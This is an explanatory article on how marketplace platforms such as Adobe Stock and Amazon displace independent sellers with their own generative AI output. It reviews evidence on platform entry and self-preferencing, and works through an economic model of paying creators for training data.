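# Generative AI and the displacement of independent sellers by marketplace platforms

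## What does it mean for a marketplace to sell its own AI output?

A marketplace platform is a company that runs a market where independent sellers offer goods to buyers, and usually takes a commission on each sale. Amazon does this for merchants and self-published authors, Apple for app developers through the App Store, and Adobe for photographers and illustrators through Adobe Stock, a library of images that businesses license. To earn commissions, the platform depends on other people making things worth buying. Generative AI, software that produces images, text, speech or code from a short written instruction, reduces that dependence because the platform can now make some of the goods itself for a few cents apiece.

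The worry is displacement, meaning a seller's loss of sales to AI output, whoever supplies it. An illustrator whose sales halve may have lost them to the platform, to a rival illustrator who uses an image generator, or to a chatbot unconnected to the marketplace. Her income falls by the same amount in each case, but who is responsible differs, and so do a regulator's options.

### What the platform and the seller each supply

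Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, describe how work is divided on one of the largest stock-image platforms, which holds almost half a billion images and videos. The artists bear the cost and risk of production. They travel, hire people to pose, obtain permissions and upload the result without knowing whether anyone wants it. In Goldberg and Lam's data, 73% of the images had never sold.

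The platform brings in the buyers, who pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images. It sets one price for nearly all images, runs the search engine, collects the money and writes the rules. Artists choose titles and tags that they hope will make their images appear in searches, but the platform keeps its ranking formula secret. It reviews every upload for technical quality and originality, and it suspends artists who hide their use of AI and removes all their images.

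Sellers can often use several platforms at once, while buyers tend to use one. An app developer can publish for both Apple's and Google's phones, but most people carry only one of the two. Li, Li and Luo (2026) build this asymmetry into a model of rival platforms in *Hybrid Platform Competition*. The asymmetry explains much of sellers' dependence on platforms, since a developer can reach a phone's owner only through the company that runs its app store.

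A company that runs a marketplace and also sells its own products in it is a dual-role platform. Li and colleagues call such platforms "hybrid" and give Amazon, the Chinese retailer JD.com, Apple and Google as examples, so the arrangement long predates generative AI. A retailer can take on this role without making anything, by buying branded goods wholesale and selling them next to the merchants' goods. A platform goes further and integrates vertically when it takes over production that its suppliers used to do. A stock library that adds an image generator both becomes a dual-role platform and integrates vertically.

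### One ten-dollar sale

On the platform that Goldberg and Lam studied, the artist receives 33% of the net price of each licence. Adobe Stock pays the same rate for photographs and illustrations, according to its *Royalty rates for content*. On a $10 licence, the artist gets $3.30 and the platform keeps $6.70.

If the buyer instead types a description into the platform's generator and pays $10 for the result, the platform pays for computing but has no artist to pay. Platforms do not publish their computing costs, but Google charges outside developers about 3.4 cents for a small image (1,024 pixels square) from its Nano Banana 2.1 model and 11.3 cents for a large one at 4K resolution. If the platform paid the 4K price, it would keep about $9.89, which is $3.19 more than it keeps from the photograph. Adobe, which trains its own Firefly models, may well pay less per image than Google charges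 outsiders, but it also has to recover the cost of training.

A buyer may need several attempts. The platform could pay for 29 attempts at 11.3 cents each before the computing cost exceeded the artist's $3.30.

Ten dollars is a convenient but high figure. Adobe's own example is a plan at $29.99 a month for ten photographs, which gives the artist 99 cents per picture and leaves Adobe about $2.01. A generated 4K image sold at the same price would leave Adobe about $2.89. On the largest subscriptions, with 350 or more images a month, the artist's guaranteed minimum is between 33 and 38 cents, depending on how many licences the artist has sold in total. Three attempts at generating a 4K image cost about 34 cents, so Adobe saves nothing if the artist would have received only the lowest minimum. Adobe therefore has much less to gain from replacing artists when it sells to its heaviest users than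 when it sells to small customers.

The platform's gain is $3.19 only if the generated image replaces a licence it would have sold anyway. If the buyer would otherwise have bought nothing or used a generator elsewhere, the platform gains the whole $9.89, about three times as much, and no artist on the platform loses a sale.

In the model of Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, 2026), a platform that pays nothing for training data keeps a share of the artists' sales but all of the AI revenue. In practice, platforms sometimes pay artists. Adobe trained the first commercial version of Firefly partly on Adobe Stock images, and it pays a yearly bonus to artists whose work it considered for training, most recently on September 17, 2026. The amount depends on how many such works each artist has and how many licences those works sold over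 twelve months. Adobe pays the bonus at its own discretion and does not let artists opt out of training. An artist also earns money when a buyer uses AI to alter the artist's stock image, or to generate a new one from it, and downloads the result (PetaPixel, *Adobe Brings Even More Generative AI to Adobe Stock*, 2024). No artist earns this payment on an image generated from a text prompt alone.

### Five ways AI can cost a seller sales

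The platform's generator is one route among five, and they differ in who gets the buyer's money.

| Route | What the buyer pays for | Who sets the price | Who keeps the revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own generator | The platform's AI output | The platform | The platform, less any payment to artists |
| Production tool | A seller's product, made partly by the platform's AI | The seller, within the platform's limits | The seller and the platform |
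| AI-made listing | Another seller's AI output | The platform or the rival seller, depending on the market | The rival seller and the platform |
| Shopping assistant | Ordinary goods that the assistant picked out | The merchant | The chosen merchant, less commission |
| Outside generator | A model developer's AI output | The developer | The developer |

Adobe Stock is a clear example of a marketplace that sells output from its own AI generator. According to Adobe's *FAQ*, customers need a subscription or credit pack to download a generated image, and the download counts against their Adobe Stock quota. Generated images therefore compete with photographs for the same quota. This is vertical integration and also disintermediation, which means cutting the independent seller out of the transaction or out of contact with the buyer.

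A platform can offer its sellers AI as a production tool that does work they used to hire people for. Amazon lets authors who publish through Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service, turn their e-books into audiobooks with a synthetic voice. The author sets a price between $3.99 and $14.99 and receives 40% of each individual sale. Amazon keeps the rest, and there is no narrator to pay. This is vertical integration because Amazon has taken over narration, but the author is still the seller and may be earning money from an audiobook that would not otherwise exist. The narrator, as the author's supplier, is the one at risk of being displaced.

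**AI-made listings.** In December 2022 the platform that Goldberg and Lam studied announced that artists could sell AI-generated images if they labelled them. The uploader gets $3.30 of a $10 licence and the platform gets $6.70, the same split as for a photograph, so the platform has no reason to prefer AI images on margin. It gains if total sales grow. Goldberg found in *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026) that they did, even while sales of images made without AI fell. Other artists can lose either because buyers prefer the AI images or through dilution, in which each product earns less because the number of products grows faster than spending. An independent seller still makes the sale, so this is neither vertical integration nor disintermediation. The line between this and the other routes can blur, because Adobe also accepts images that artists made with Firefly. In that case the platform's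 AI made the picture, but an independent seller offers it and collects the royalty.

Amazon added a shopping assistant called Rufus to its app in 2024. If a parent asks such an assistant for a child's raincoat under 40 dollars and gets three suggestions, a merchant whose coat would have ranked twelfth in ordinary search results loses the chance of a sale, even though the same coats are on offer and the AI has generated only advice. The merchants whose coats are suggested can still make the sale but may lose contact with the customer, because the parent never visits their pages. This is disintermediation without vertical integration. If the assistant favours the platform's own raincoat, the platform is also self-preferencing, which means giving its own products better placement or terms than those of its sellers.

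Buyers can use an image generator from outside the marketplace. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare*, for example, is available directly to developers at $30 per million tokens (the units in which AI companies meter output). When a designer uses such a tool instead of buying a stock photograph, the artist loses $3.30 and the platform loses $6.70. Goldberg and Lam thought buyers were less likely to do this with stock images than in other markets, because they mainly pay a platform for reputable sourcing and clear copyright. That argument is reasonable, but it weakens as model developers offer similar legal cover.

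### How to tell whether the platform is responsible

Counting AI products does not measure displacement, which depends on what would have happened without them. Publishers Weekly's *Kindle Direct Publishing Will Beta Test Virtual Voice Narrated Audiobooks* reported that only 4% of titles self-published through Kindle Direct Publishing had an audiobook when Amazon announced its synthetic narration. Most authors who use the tool were probably never going to hire a narrator. Narrators lose work only when an author would otherwise have hired one, and counting synthetic audiobooks does not show how often that happens.

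The number of artists who leave a platform is also an unreliable measure of displacement. Luo and colleagues distinguish displacement from exit because an artist may lose every sale but stay on the platform for the income from training data. Artists also leave without being displaced. According to the abstract published by Compass Lexecon (2026), a study of Lofter, a Chinese site where people post art and fan fiction, found that creators cut back their activity in response to what the platform communicated about AI's role, rather than to specific tools. Some stopped posting out of protest or fear before any AI product had taken a sale from them.

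A good case against a platform would therefore use sales to show that sellers sold less than they otherwise would have, that the decline began when the platform launched its own AI product and not when outside generators became popular, and that the same buyers were now using their allowance on the platform's output in the same subjects. Platforms hold the download records that would prove the last point, but outside researchers mostly have to rely on comparisons.

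The usual comparison is difference-in-differences. The researcher takes a group that some change affected and a similar group that it did not affect, measures how much each one moved, and subtracts. Imagine a stock library that starts to allow AI images of landscapes but forbids them for pictures of branded goods. The monthly sales of images made without AI, in invented numbers, are these:

| | Before | After | Change |
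|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes (AI images allowed) | 1,000 | 700 | −300 |
| Branded goods (AI images forbidden) | 1,000 | 900 | −100 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −200 |

Landscape photographers lost 300 sales. Photographers of branded goods, who faced no AI competition on the site, lost 100, perhaps because advertisers were spending less that year. The estimated effect of the new policy is the remaining 200 lost sales. This estimate depends on the assumption that landscape photographers would also have lost 100 sales without the policy. Researchers usually check whether sales in the two groups followed similar trends before the change. Similar trends would make the assumption more believable but wouldn't prove it.

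Goldberg and Lam used this design because the platform they studied did not allow AI for images that feature real brands or serve as news. They checked the earlier trends. To address spillovers, such as artists moving from landscapes to branded goods, they repeated the analysis with more weight on the branded markets whose images were least like the others, and the results were largely the same.

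A harder problem is that outside generators may hurt one group more than the other. A magazine that needs a picture of a real Starbucks shopfront cannot use a generated one, but it can often use a generated picture of a mountain. If outside generators alone had taken 50 landscape sales and no branded ones, the 200 lost sales would include those 50, and the platform's policy would have caused the other 150. Researchers can sometimes study outside generators separately. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators* compares illustrators with comic artists on the Japanese art site Pixiv after the launch of a prominent image generator. The launch affected comic artists less because a comic needs the same style from one picture to the next.

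Goldberg and Lam compare groups that differ in whether sellers may list AI images, so their estimates concern competition from other sellers much more than the platform's own generator. To isolate the generator's effect, a researcher would need to compare subjects it allows with subjects it blocks, or countries where the platform launched it earlier with countries where it launched later. For a production tool such as a synthetic voice, the researcher would compare the hiring of narrators in languages with and without one. A shopping assistant is easier to test, at least for the company that runs it, which can switch the assistant on for a random half of its customers and see which merchants lose sales.

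## What happened to sellers when platforms competed with them before generative AI?

Economists have studied competition between platforms and their own sellers mostly on Amazon and in Apple's and Google's app stores. Sellers often put less effort into a product once the platform offered it or seemed about to, while buyers often gained. Economists know much less about sellers' incomes, because they mostly had to work from public data such as prices, sales rankings, reviews and software updates.

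### Which products Amazon chose

Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, recorded 163,853 products in electronics, toys, sports goods and household goods that only independent merchants were selling on Amazon in June 2013. ("Complementors" are the outside firms whose products make a platform worth visiting.) By April 2014, Amazon had begun selling 4,852 of these products, or 3%. It bought the same products from suppliers rather than making copies, and offered them alongside the merchants, usually with free shipping.

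Amazon mostly chose products that were already doing well. The odds that it would start selling a product were 25% higher if the product had an average rating above four stars than if it had no ratings, and they rose by 18% with each doubling of the price. They also rose by 22% with each doubling of the number of sellers, probably because a product that many merchants stock is easy to buy wholesale.

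Amazon tended to avoid products that took work to sell. Shoppers can post questions on a product's page, and for every additional answer a month that merchants gave, the odds that Amazon would start selling the product were about 10% lower. Zhu and Liu could not tell whether Amazon wanted those merchants to keep up the effort or did not want to answer the questions itself. They compare Amazon with the chipmaker Intel, which mostly avoided competing with the firms that built devices around its processors. Those firms had to invest heavily before they could sell anything, and might not have done so if they had expected Intel to enter their markets.

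Amazon appears to have let merchants find out what people wanted and then started selling the same products itself. Zhu and Liu concede that Amazon might have picked those products without looking at its merchants' results. But they point out that Amazon was less likely to start selling a product when the merchant paid to use its warehouses and delivery service, which should not have mattered if Amazon ignored merchants when choosing products.

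### How the merchants responded

To measure the effect of Amazon's entry, Zhu and Liu matched each product that Amazon had started selling with a similar one that it had not. By April 2014 the two groups had similar prices and ratings, but shipping cost $1.84 less on the products that Amazon sold. Those products also had sales ranks 57% lower, which means they sold more. However, the ranking covers purchases from every seller of a product, so Amazon may have made all the extra sales.

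More than 40% of merchants stopped selling a given product within the ten months even when Amazon did not start selling it, and the share was 6 percentage points higher when Amazon did. Merchants who had competed with Amazon on at least one product also cut their whole range by 24.1% compared with merchants who had not. They were slightly less likely to use Amazon's warehouses afterwards, although using them might have lowered the risk of Amazon entering more of their product markets.

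The 24.1% is uncertain because Zhu and Liu checked only one product in 200, so some merchants they counted as unaffected were probably competing with Amazon on products outside the sample. Amazon also did not choose its targets at random, so hidden differences between the matched products could have affected the product-level results. Zhu and Liu calculated that such a difference would have to shift the odds of entry by 30% to cancel the weakest of these results. They consider that unlikely, since the hidden factor would also have to predict the outcome very well. But 30% is not much more than the effect of a rating above four stars, so the weaker results are less secure than the stronger ones.

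A platform can also remove merchants by contract. In 2018 Apple gave Amazon privileged access to its products, and Amazon restricted the independent merchants who had been selling them. In a preliminary draft, *Demand Steering and Market Selection*, Li and Shakhgildyan (2026) compared iPad listings across countries and found that the number of sellers fell by nearly 90% and the number of products by more than half. Smaller merchants and older models accounted for most of the exits. The exits alone did not raise prices, so a buyer who wanted a current iPad may have noticed little.

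### When Google threatened app developers, and when it arrived

App developers can react before a platform enters their market. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, treated Apple's entry into an app market as a signal to Android developers that Google might follow. Apple entered 31 app markets between 2007 and 2015, and Google entered 84% of them, usually after Apple. An Android developer who saw Apple release a podcast app could therefore guess that Google would release one too.

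Wen and Zhu followed three such markets: flashlights, podcasts and tools that lock a phone to a single app. They used difference-in-differences to compare the threatened apps with other developers' apps in the same category. Developers cut innovation on the threatened apps, measured by updates, by 5.1% and raised prices by 1.8%, as one would expect if they were collecting the last profits from a product. The developers stayed on Android, and as entry came closer they updated their other apps 4% more often and released 3% to 10% more new apps.

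Developers whose threatened apps were popular instead increased innovation on them by 7.8%. Wen and Zhu had predicted this, reasoning that a developer with many users might survive Google's entry or persuade Google to buy the app. They also doubt that the average cutback hurt users, since many apps had similar features and another flashlight app would add little. Three markets are a small base for general conclusions, though, and flashlight apps are very easy to replace.

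Some developers made more major updates to their apps after Google entered their market. On May 28, 2015, Google released Google Photos, a free app for organising and editing pictures, with unlimited storage. In *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation*, Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2016) compared 1,266 photography apps with 5,700 entertainment apps in the three months before and after the launch. They counted an update as major if the developer's release notes contained words such as "new" or "feature". After the launch, the monthly chance of a major update rose by 9.6 percentage points more for photography apps than for entertainment apps. This is a very large increase, given that fewer than 2% of the monthly observations in the whole sample included a major update.

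Developers might have updated their apps more because they were trying to keep up with Google, or because Google's publicity brought new users to photography apps in general. Foerderer and colleagues did not find the fall in ratings they would have expected if users had begun to think less of the apps, and apps whose ratings did slip were no more likely to be updated. But the number of reviews rose. In a version of the analysis that covered only the months after the launch, accounting for the additional reviews reduced the launch's estimated effect from 7.1 to 4.5 percentage points. Extra attention therefore seems to explain a little over a third of the increase. In the journal version of *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation*, which covers 6,620 apps, larger and more diversified developers benefited most from this attention.

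Google's threat to enter a market and its actual launch may have had opposite effects because a threat brings no new users. Google Photos had extensive press coverage and 100 million monthly users within five months, and some of those people presumably tried other photography apps too. Developers also had little reason to expect the launch, since Google had mostly kept out of their markets until then. Neither pair of results shows whether developers earned more or less, because a developer may pay for an update while losing customers.

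Later work suggests there is no single general answer. Leyden (2026), in *Sherlocking*, examined 23 occasions between 2016 and 2021 when Apple added an app or feature that competed with outside developers, using similar Android apps as the main comparison. Many of the markets had no measurable change in prices, quality or other outcomes, and the effects fell mainly on the apps most like Apple's. Jamison, Tęcza and Wang (2023), in *Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace*, found that Apple's own apps helped outside developers and encouraged innovation, but did not find the same on Android. Apple may also choose markets differently from Amazon. Leyden reports that Halckenhaeusser and co-authors found Apple entered categories with dissatisfied users, little innovation and a few dominant sellers.

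### Amazon's own brands and its search results

Amazon resells other companies' goods and also sells products under its own brands, or private labels, such as Amazon Basics and Solimo. These have included batteries, paper towels, painkillers and T-shirts. A private label takes sales from competing brands even if Amazon treats every product equally. Amazon also controls the search page, so it could favor its own products there, a practice called self-preferencing.

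In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) used a browser extension to record what 184 frequent Amazon shoppers saw. Amazon's brands made up only 1.3% of the results in 3,019 searches, but they appeared about six places higher than other products in the same search, partly because they had lower prices and more reviews. Among products with similar prices, reviews, delivery and relevance to the search, Amazon's brands were still almost four places higher. By comparison, paying for an advertisement moved a product up about six and a half places. A few places can matter, because in 72% of searches the shopper never went past the first page.

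This is good evidence that Amazon's brands ranked higher than their visible features would predict, but weaker evidence of favouritism. Farronato and colleagues could not see how often shoppers clicked on or bought each product, and a neutral ranking might use those figures. Waldfogel (2024) raises the same objection to such tests. Researchers who measured each offer's visibility across whole Amazon sites, instead of its position in single searches, found almost no self-preferencing in three countries.

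Waldfogel's own estimate, in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, is much larger. Across more than 8 million search results on 22 of Amazon's national sites, Amazon's products ranked 24 places better than others with similar basic characteristics. He controlled for fewer characteristics than Farronato and colleagues, which may explain some of the difference. The lead shrank from about 30 places shortly after September 2023, when the European Union named Amazon a "gatekeeper", a status that brings special competition rules. Shoppers' tastes are unlikely to have changed at the same time, so at least part of the lead was probably Amazon's choice.

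Amazon's products also began to disappear from search results during 2023, according to research on millions of listings reported in *Amazon dialed down self-preferencing amid EU, US scrutiny, economist says* (May, 2025). Search listings don't show whether Amazon hid the products or stopped selling them, but either way, its brands had become less visible before image and text generators had much effect on retail.

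### Who would have made the sale?

Rankings do not reveal whether Amazon's brands displaced anyone. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, tested this more directly with an experiment. They asked 1,579 American shoppers to choose products on Amazon in categories such as batteries, socks and trash bags, and gave each of them a one-in-three chance of receiving one of the products they chose. For a random third or so of the participants, the browser extension removed Amazon's brands from the search results. These are the products that people picked in the categories where Amazon had its own brands:

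| | Amazon's brands visible | Amazon's brands hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices that were Amazon brands | 9% | 2% |
| Average price | $21.16 | $20.58 |
| Average rating out of five | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Average number of reviews | 27,718 | 19,085 |

The share did not fall to zero because the extension could not hide everything. When Amazon's brands were hidden, shoppers chose products with similar prices and ratings but fewer reviews. They did not search longer or visit other retailers' websites more. This suggests that Amazon's brands in these categories took most of their sales from other brands on Amazon, not from rival retailers.

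Independent sellers would not necessarily have made those sales. Amazon also resells many well-known brands, and the researchers could not reliably measure who was selling each product. Participants also had to choose something in each category, so the experiment could not show how many would otherwise have bought nothing.

Buyers valued the Amazon brands. Farronato and colleagues used shoppers' choices to build a model of demand and estimated that removing the brands would reduce consumer surplus (the difference between what a purchase is worth to buyers and what they pay) by 5.4%, or 17 cents per search. About a tenth of the loss came from higher prices at other sellers, and the rest from having fewer products to choose from. They later revised the loss to 5.5%. Moving Amazon's brands down the page did not help shoppers in the model either, because some people prefer those brands and would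 have had more trouble finding them.

These figures describe the short run. The participants were frequent Amazon customers who shopped on a computer, and the model leaves out new products that other firms might launch if Amazon withdrew. Fradkin became an Amazon employee in August 2025, after the team had completed the research.

### What kept platforms from entering more markets

Participants in the experiment chose Amazon's brands about one time in eleven, but in categories where Amazon had many products. Those brands made up only 2.5% of the products in participants' past orders, compared with almost 20% for private labels in physical shops. Apple's 23 moves in five and a half years are also few compared with the 14.4 million apps in Leyden's data for the Apple and Google stores.

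Cost explains much of this restraint. Amazon had to buy, store and ship its stock, and Zhu and Liu found that it avoided products with high shipping costs. Its own brands also needed a manufacturer for every item. Apps don't need warehouses, but engineers have to build them and keep them working on each new phone. Because every product costs money to add, a platform has good reason to wait until a seller has shown that people want it.

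Platforms also had reasons not to compete with their sellers. Amazon already earned a commission on each merchant's sale without taking any risk on stock, and merchants who felt cheated could move to eBay or Walmart. Zhu and Liu mention both considerations. Amazon still competed with merchants, but these considerations made it worthwhile for only some products.

Generative AI removes the cost of each new product only for digital products. Amazon still has to buy and ship every raincoat it sells. But an image generator makes a picture after the buyer describes it, so the platform needs no stock and does not have to predict which pictures will sell.

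This also undermines Zhu and Liu's advice to sellers. They suggested that merchants could lower their risk by offering many products that each sell modestly, because the platform would go after the best-sellers. A photographer with thousands of pictures of obscure subjects might once have been fairly safe for that reason. A generator can supply an obscure picture for the same few cents as a popular one, if it was trained on enough similar images.

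## When does a platform profit from replacing its sellers with AI?

Before there was evidence from Amazon, Jiang, Jerath and Srinivasan (2011), in *Firm Strategies in the “Mid Tail” of Platform-Based Retailing*, modelled a company like it that lets its sellers test the market first. The platform doesn't know in advance what people want, so it watches the early sales of independent merchants, takes over the products that do well and leaves the rest. A merchant who understands this has a reason to hide a success by giving slightly worse service, which the platform cannot observe, so that his sales stay too low to attract its attention.

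Once the platform knows what sells, whether it profits from replacing the sellers depends on cost. Etro's *e-Commerce platforms and self-preferencing* (2023), a survey of this theory by an economist who has consulted for Amazon, gives the simplest case. Suppose many merchants sell the same lamp, which costs each of them $8, and the platform takes 20% of the price. Competition pushes the price down to $10, so a merchant gets back his $8 and the platform earns $2 per lamp. If the platform also pays $8 for the lamp and sells it for $10, it earns the same $2. It gains from taking over only if it can supply the lamp for less, and in that case it also charges buyers less.

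Merchants often face little competition, though. The only seller of a particular lamp might charge $15. If the platform lists the same lamp at $12, he has to cut his price to about $12 to sell any, and buyers save money whoever makes the sale. Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022) found in *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?* that banning platforms from selling can hurt buyers for this reason, even when the platform copies products and favours its own. In the cases they consider most realistic, rules against copying and self-preferencing worked better than a ban.

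*Hybrid Platform Model* (Anderson and Bedre-Defolie, 2021) reaches the opposite conclusion about a ban. In its model, many small sellers enter and leave freely, and a platform with a better or cheaper product of its own raises the commission on everyone else. Some sellers leave, the others raise their prices, and buyers end up worse off even though the platform's product has improved. A ban helps buyers, provided that the platform returns to being a pure marketplace and doesn't become an ordinary shop.

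Much of this disagreement is about the commission. Etro notes that a platform also loses income when sellers leave, so it may cut the commission to win them back, but economists' models differ on whether this effect is the stronger one. A ban on self-preferencing could push commissions up. According to Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Preferencing and Welfare in Hybrid Platforms*, a platform that favours its own products keeps the market from becoming overcrowded with sellers, and without that option it may charge sellers more.

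### What changes when the AI learns from the sellers

These models suggest that a platform should replace its sellers on a large scale if a new product costs almost nothing to create. By the rule in the lamp example, a stock library that saves about $3 on a $10 image should switch at once. In Anderson and Bedre-Defolie's model, a platform always sells its own product if that product has no fixed cost. If the product is also good enough, the platform sets a commission so high that no independent seller stays.

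Unlike a lamp, an image generator may have been built from the pictures of the platform's own sellers. If artists can take those pictures with them when they leave, the platform needs to keep the artists. They might then exploit the platform's dependence by threatening to withdraw their training data, which economists call hold-up. Luo and colleagues built their November 2026 model to find out how far this threat protects creators' sales, and whether it still does once the platform has to pay creators for the data.

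In Luo and colleagues' model, two creators sell through one platform. Buyers' tastes lie on a line from 0 to 1, which could run, for example, from plain, minimalist pictures to colourful cartoons. The weaker creator is at 0 and the stronger at 1. A buyer values a creator's work at its quality minus the distance between her taste and the creator's style, and buys if that value exceeds the price. The platform charges one price for both creators' work, as stock libraries mostly do, and a separate price for AI output.

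If the platform has trained the AI on both creators' work, the AI can match any taste exactly, so distance does not reduce its value to buyers. Its quality equals a base level, which it would have without their data, plus half of each creator's quality. Buyers can also buy nothing or use a general chatbot elsewhere, and both options are worth zero in the model.

The platform first sets its prices. Creators then decide whether to stay, and buyers choose last. A creator who leaves takes her work and data with her.

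### A worked example

Suppose the weaker creator's work has a quality of 0.6 and the stronger creator's 0.8, in the same made-up unit of money as the prices. Creators receive 40% of their sales. Staying on the platform costs each creator one-thirtieth of her quality, which is 0.02 for the weaker creator and about 0.027 for the stronger. The AI's base quality is 0, so after training on both creators' work its quality is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

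Before the platform adds AI, its best price for the creators' work is 0.35. A buyer at distance 0.25 from the weaker creator values her work at 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35, so she sells to the nearest 25% of buyers. The stronger creator sells to the nearest 45%. The remaining 30%, whose tastes fall between the two creators, buy nothing.

Luo and colleagues compare two ways of adding AI. Without pay, creators have to allow training as a condition of selling on the platform, which keeps all the revenue from AI output. With pay, creators can refuse, and those who agree share 40% of the AI revenue equally. Their formulas give these results for the example:

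| | Before AI | AI without pay for data | AI with pay for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Price of AI output | – | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Buyers served by weaker creator | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Buyers served by stronger creator | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Buyers served by AI | – | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Buyers who buy nothing | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Platform's profit | 0.147 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
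| Weaker creator's earnings after costs | 0.015 | 0 | 0.113 |
| Stronger creator's earnings after costs | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.121 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.133 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

Paying the creators doesn't change the AI's quality or price, but it makes them lose nearly all their remaining sales. Both creators also earn the most when they are paid.

The platform profits from AI in either case, but part of the gain comes from selling to new buyers rather than from replacing creators. If it had left the creators' price at 0.35 and sold AI output at 0.70 only to the 0.30 of buyers who used to buy nothing, its profit would have risen from 0.147 to 0.357. That increase is more than half of what it gains when it doesn't pay creators. The rest comes from raising the creators' price so that some of their buyers switch to AI.

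### Why pay removes the reason to protect sales

When the platform doesn't pay for data, it keeps the whole 0.70 from an AI sale but only 0.30 from a creator's sale at a price of 0.50. It would therefore like to make the creators' work more expensive and move more buyers to AI. It cannot, because the weaker creator would leave. At a price *P* she sells to 0.6 − *P* of the buyers and receives 40% of the revenue, so she covers her cost of 0.02 only if

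0.4 × *P* × (0.6 − *P*) ≥ 0.02.

The highest price that satisfies this is 0.50. At 0.55 she would sell to only 0.05 of the buyers, earn 0.011 and go.

If the weaker creator left, the platform would earn less than it did before it had AI. It could train the AI only on the stronger creator's work, so the AI's quality would fall to 0.4, and buyers whose tastes were far from that creator's style would have to work harder at their prompts. The distance between a buyer's taste and that style would then count against the AI exactly as much as it counts against the stronger creator's own work, so all buyers would prefer the same one. If they preferred the AI, the stronger creator would sell nothing and leave too, taking the last of the training data. If they preferred her work, the AI would sell nothing. In either case the platform would earn at most 0.096.

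Sharing AI revenue with creators breaks this link between the creator's sales and her data. The weaker creator's half of the creators' share comes to 0.133, more than six times what it costs her to stay, so she stays even if nobody buys her work. The platform no longer has to keep the price low to retain her. It sets a price of 0.75, which is more than her work is worth to anyone, so she sells nothing and only supplies training data.

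The stronger creator keeps a few customers because the platform earns slightly more when they buy her pictures. When the platform pays creators, it keeps 60% of every sale, which is 0.45 on one of her pictures at 0.75 and 0.42 on an AI image at 0.70. Only the 5% of buyers whose tastes are closest to hers will pay 0.75.

The weaker creator cannot recover her sales by refusing to allow training, because the platform has already set the price of her work at 0.75, and at that price she would sell nothing. Without her data, the AI would also sell nothing at 0.70, and she would lose her 0.133.

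In this example, the platform earns about 0.12 less if it pays creators, so it would pay only if a law required it to. A platform might choose to pay if creators found it expensive to stay. Without pay, it would have to give the weaker creator lower prices and more customers to keep her, and sharing the AI revenue eventually becomes cheaper. In the example, this happens when staying costs her more than about 0.032, over nine-tenths of the 0.035 she earned before AI. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) describes a 2025 version of Luo and colleagues' model that lacked this exception, so the platform always earned most without pay.

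Buyers lose because the platform charges exactly what AI output is worth to them, so a buyer who switches gains nothing from the purchase. Buyers still get good value from a creator's work at 0.35, less at 0.50, and almost none at 0.75. However, the combined surplus of buyers, creators and the platform is higher with pay (0.657) than without it (0.623), because people who used to settle for a picture far from their taste now get one that matches it.

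### What better AI does

In the case without pay, raising the AI's base quality from 0 to 0.1 lets the platform charge 0.80 for AI output instead of 0.70 and earn 0.60 instead of 0.54. The creators get no share of this gain, but the price and sales of their work do not change, because the weaker creator was already earning only just enough to stay. Luo and colleagues find that this holds however much the AI improves, within the limits of their assumptions.

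When creators are paid for their data, the same improvement lets the AI serve every buyer. The stronger creator loses her last customers because AI output is now as good as her work and fits each buyer's taste. Each creator receives 0.16 for her data, and further improvements raise that payment. The weaker creator ends up with slightly more than the stronger one after costs, because they are paid equally and staying costs her less.

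These results assume that the platform's own AI improves while outside alternatives stay the same. A better general image model would improve both the platform's generator and the outside ones available to buyers. If a chatbot offered buyers something worth 0.2 to them, the platform could charge at most 0.50 for AI output of quality 0.7, and fewer people would buy the creators' work at any given price. Creators could then lose sales to better AI even on a platform trying to protect them.

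### Can creators really take their data away?

Creators are protected without pay only if the AI cannot earn money without their data and they can withdraw that data by leaving.

Luo and colleagues justify the assumption about the AI by pointing out that buyers can use general-purpose AI elsewhere, so the platform has to offer something extra, which its creators' work can supply. This is sensible, but the assumption is stronger than it looks. In the model, an AI with a base quality of 1 would be better than either creator but still couldn't sell without their data, because getting the right picture out of it would take effort worth 1. General image generators now follow short descriptions well enough that this estimate of the effort looks too pessimistic for many ordinary subjects.

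The extra value a platform offers also doesn't have to come from its creators. A stock library could put an outside company's model behind its own search box and sell legal cover and a familiar subscription. If that attracts enough customers, the creators lose their bargaining power, and the platform would have reason to keep them only for the money it makes on their sales and whatever their data adds to the AI's quality.

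Creators' ability to withdraw their pictures matters even more. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a platform with permanent rights to the pictures it already has would have less reason to protect creators' sales. In the example, a platform with such rights and no duty to pay creators could raise the price of human work until nobody bought it, then sell AI output to everyone for 0.70 and keep all the revenue. Its profit of 0.70 would be the highest of any case, and the creators would earn nothing.

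On that platform, by contrast, a duty to pay could not displace creators further, because they would already have lost all their sales. Each would receive at least 0.133 that she would otherwise not get. Whether compensation increases displacement, as Luo and colleagues' title suggests, therefore depends largely on the contract. They consider their assumption most relevant when training licences need renewing or when the AI needs a flow of new content. New phones, fashions and buildings create some need for new pictures, but a picture of a mountain from 2015 probably trains a generator as well as one from this year.

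Real payment schemes can also fall between the two regimes, as Adobe's bonus without an opt-out does.

Some of the other assumptions matter less. If prompting the AI takes effort even after it has learned from both creators, the platform can still displace the weaker one. In the example, she regains some sales only when that effort exceeds about 0.24, or a third of the AI's quality, and the AI stops earning money at 0.70. Dividing the creators' money by quality instead of equally would move 0.019 from the weaker creator to the stronger without changing anyone's sales. But a creator whose data adds very little to the AI might then receive too little to stay, while under an equal split she can receive enough.

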